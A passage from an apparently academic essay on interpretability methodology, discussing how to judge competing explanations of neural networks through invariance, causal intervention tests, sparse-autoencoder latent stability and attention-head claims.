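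A coarse description can still be very informative. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) gives the example of temperature, which leaves out the position and speed of individual molecules. Temperature doesn't depend on how we describe the molecules, it appears in several different physical theories, and it supports predictions about systems nobody has measured. The paper argues that explanations work by leaving things out. *From Grounding to Stabilisation* (2026) ranks competing models by the range of changes their invariants survive, provided the models remain useful for intervention. Without that condition, "addition modulo 59" would rank first.

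One way to check whether an explanation has content is to describe a network that does the task but would refute the explanation. MLP-Concat would refute the Pizza explanation, because its first layer keeps the two inputs on separate circles instead of adding them. No such network could exist for the map from a torus to a circle, because every network that does the task shares that map. Researchers can apply this check before they look for recurrence, and then prefer the coarsest description that still makes the predictions they need.

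### Uniqueness and usefulness

Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for one small network and ask whether that matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict and control what the network does. Classical mechanics offers a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Defenders of distributed alignment search made a similar argument in the dispute over illusory directions in activation patching. They replied to Makelov and colleagues that the directions the method finds still predict and control the output, even if patching them activates a dormant pathway. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goal resolved the dispute.

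However, an explanation that predicts a network's output may not let us control it, as an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. A network copies an input bit X into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If we test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero, then A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the network's output perfectly.

Suppose an engineer accepts "A" as the explanation because it predicts every output, and deletes A to remove the behaviour. B still carries the bit, so the output doesn't change. Setting B to 1 when X is 0 would have caught the mistake, because the network then outputs 1 but the circuit with only A outputs 0. The same test on A rules out the circuit with only B. Only the circuit with both A and B matches the network under every such intervention.

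The pragmatic view is therefore reasonable if the tests cover the interventions that someone intends to make. Explanations that agree on all of those interventions are interchangeable for that purpose, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm also needs such tests, to distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives. Using fewer tests doesn't help, because an explanation that passes all of them also passes any smaller set.

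A safety auditor often can't run the test that matters, because it may involve a situation nobody has thought of. Explanations that agree on every available test may disagree about what the model will do there. The auditor needs to know which explanations fit the results so far and what each predicts, since relying on just one of them gives less protection.

### Three claims

The claim "This network uses the Pizza algorithm" is about one network, so it doesn't have to be true of others. It does have to hold when that network is rewritten in a way that leaves its output probabilities unchanged, and neither of Zhong and colleagues' measurements is fully unaffected by such rewriting. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes distance irrelevance if the number depends on the inputs. Subtracting the average logit for each input pair would fix this.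 Gradient symmetricity stays the same when the embeddings are rotated. But in a network without normalization, stretching the embeddings and compensating in the later weights can change an intermediate score, such as Model B's 33 per cent. It can't change a perfect score, and Model A's was over 99 per cent.

The claim can also change with the choice of analysis, because the same network can look like a Pizza in its first hidden layer and like a Clock in its logits, so it is safer to say which layer the claim covers. The claim that the ReLU layer in Model A receives only the sum of the two embeddings follows from the design and doesn't depend on either analysis. The claim that networks with constant attention learn the Pizza is about a population of networks, so it has to be tested on many seeds.

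The claim that a latent is a feature of the model is also about one model, and the latent should reappear when the autoencoder's seed or dictionary size changes. In GPT-2, only about half of the latents reliably reappeared when only the seed changed. A readable description is weak evidence for the claim, because latents from a GPT-2 with random weights can have one too. A better test is to change the activations along the latent's direction and see whether the model's output changes as the description predicts. This test doesn't depend on the rest of the dictionary, so it can support the claim that the model uses that direction. It can't establish that a dictionary's 16,384 latents are the model's features, because that would require the whole dictionary to be stable.

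The claim "this head attends to the previous token" still holds when we transform the queries and keys together, because attention patterns stay the same. Trott found that heads behaved consistently from story to story. Trott also tried a second measure, which divides the attention to the previous token by each token's attention to itself. This gave essentially the same results for when such heads develop, but not for where they are located, so researchers should state which measure they used when they make claims about location.

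After retraining, "this head" no longer refers to anything, so the claim has to become "some head attends to the previous token". Mamba has no attention heads, so the claim has to weaken further to "some component combines each token with the one before it". Mamba's short convolution makes this true of Mamba, but the same claim would be true of almost any model that uses word order.
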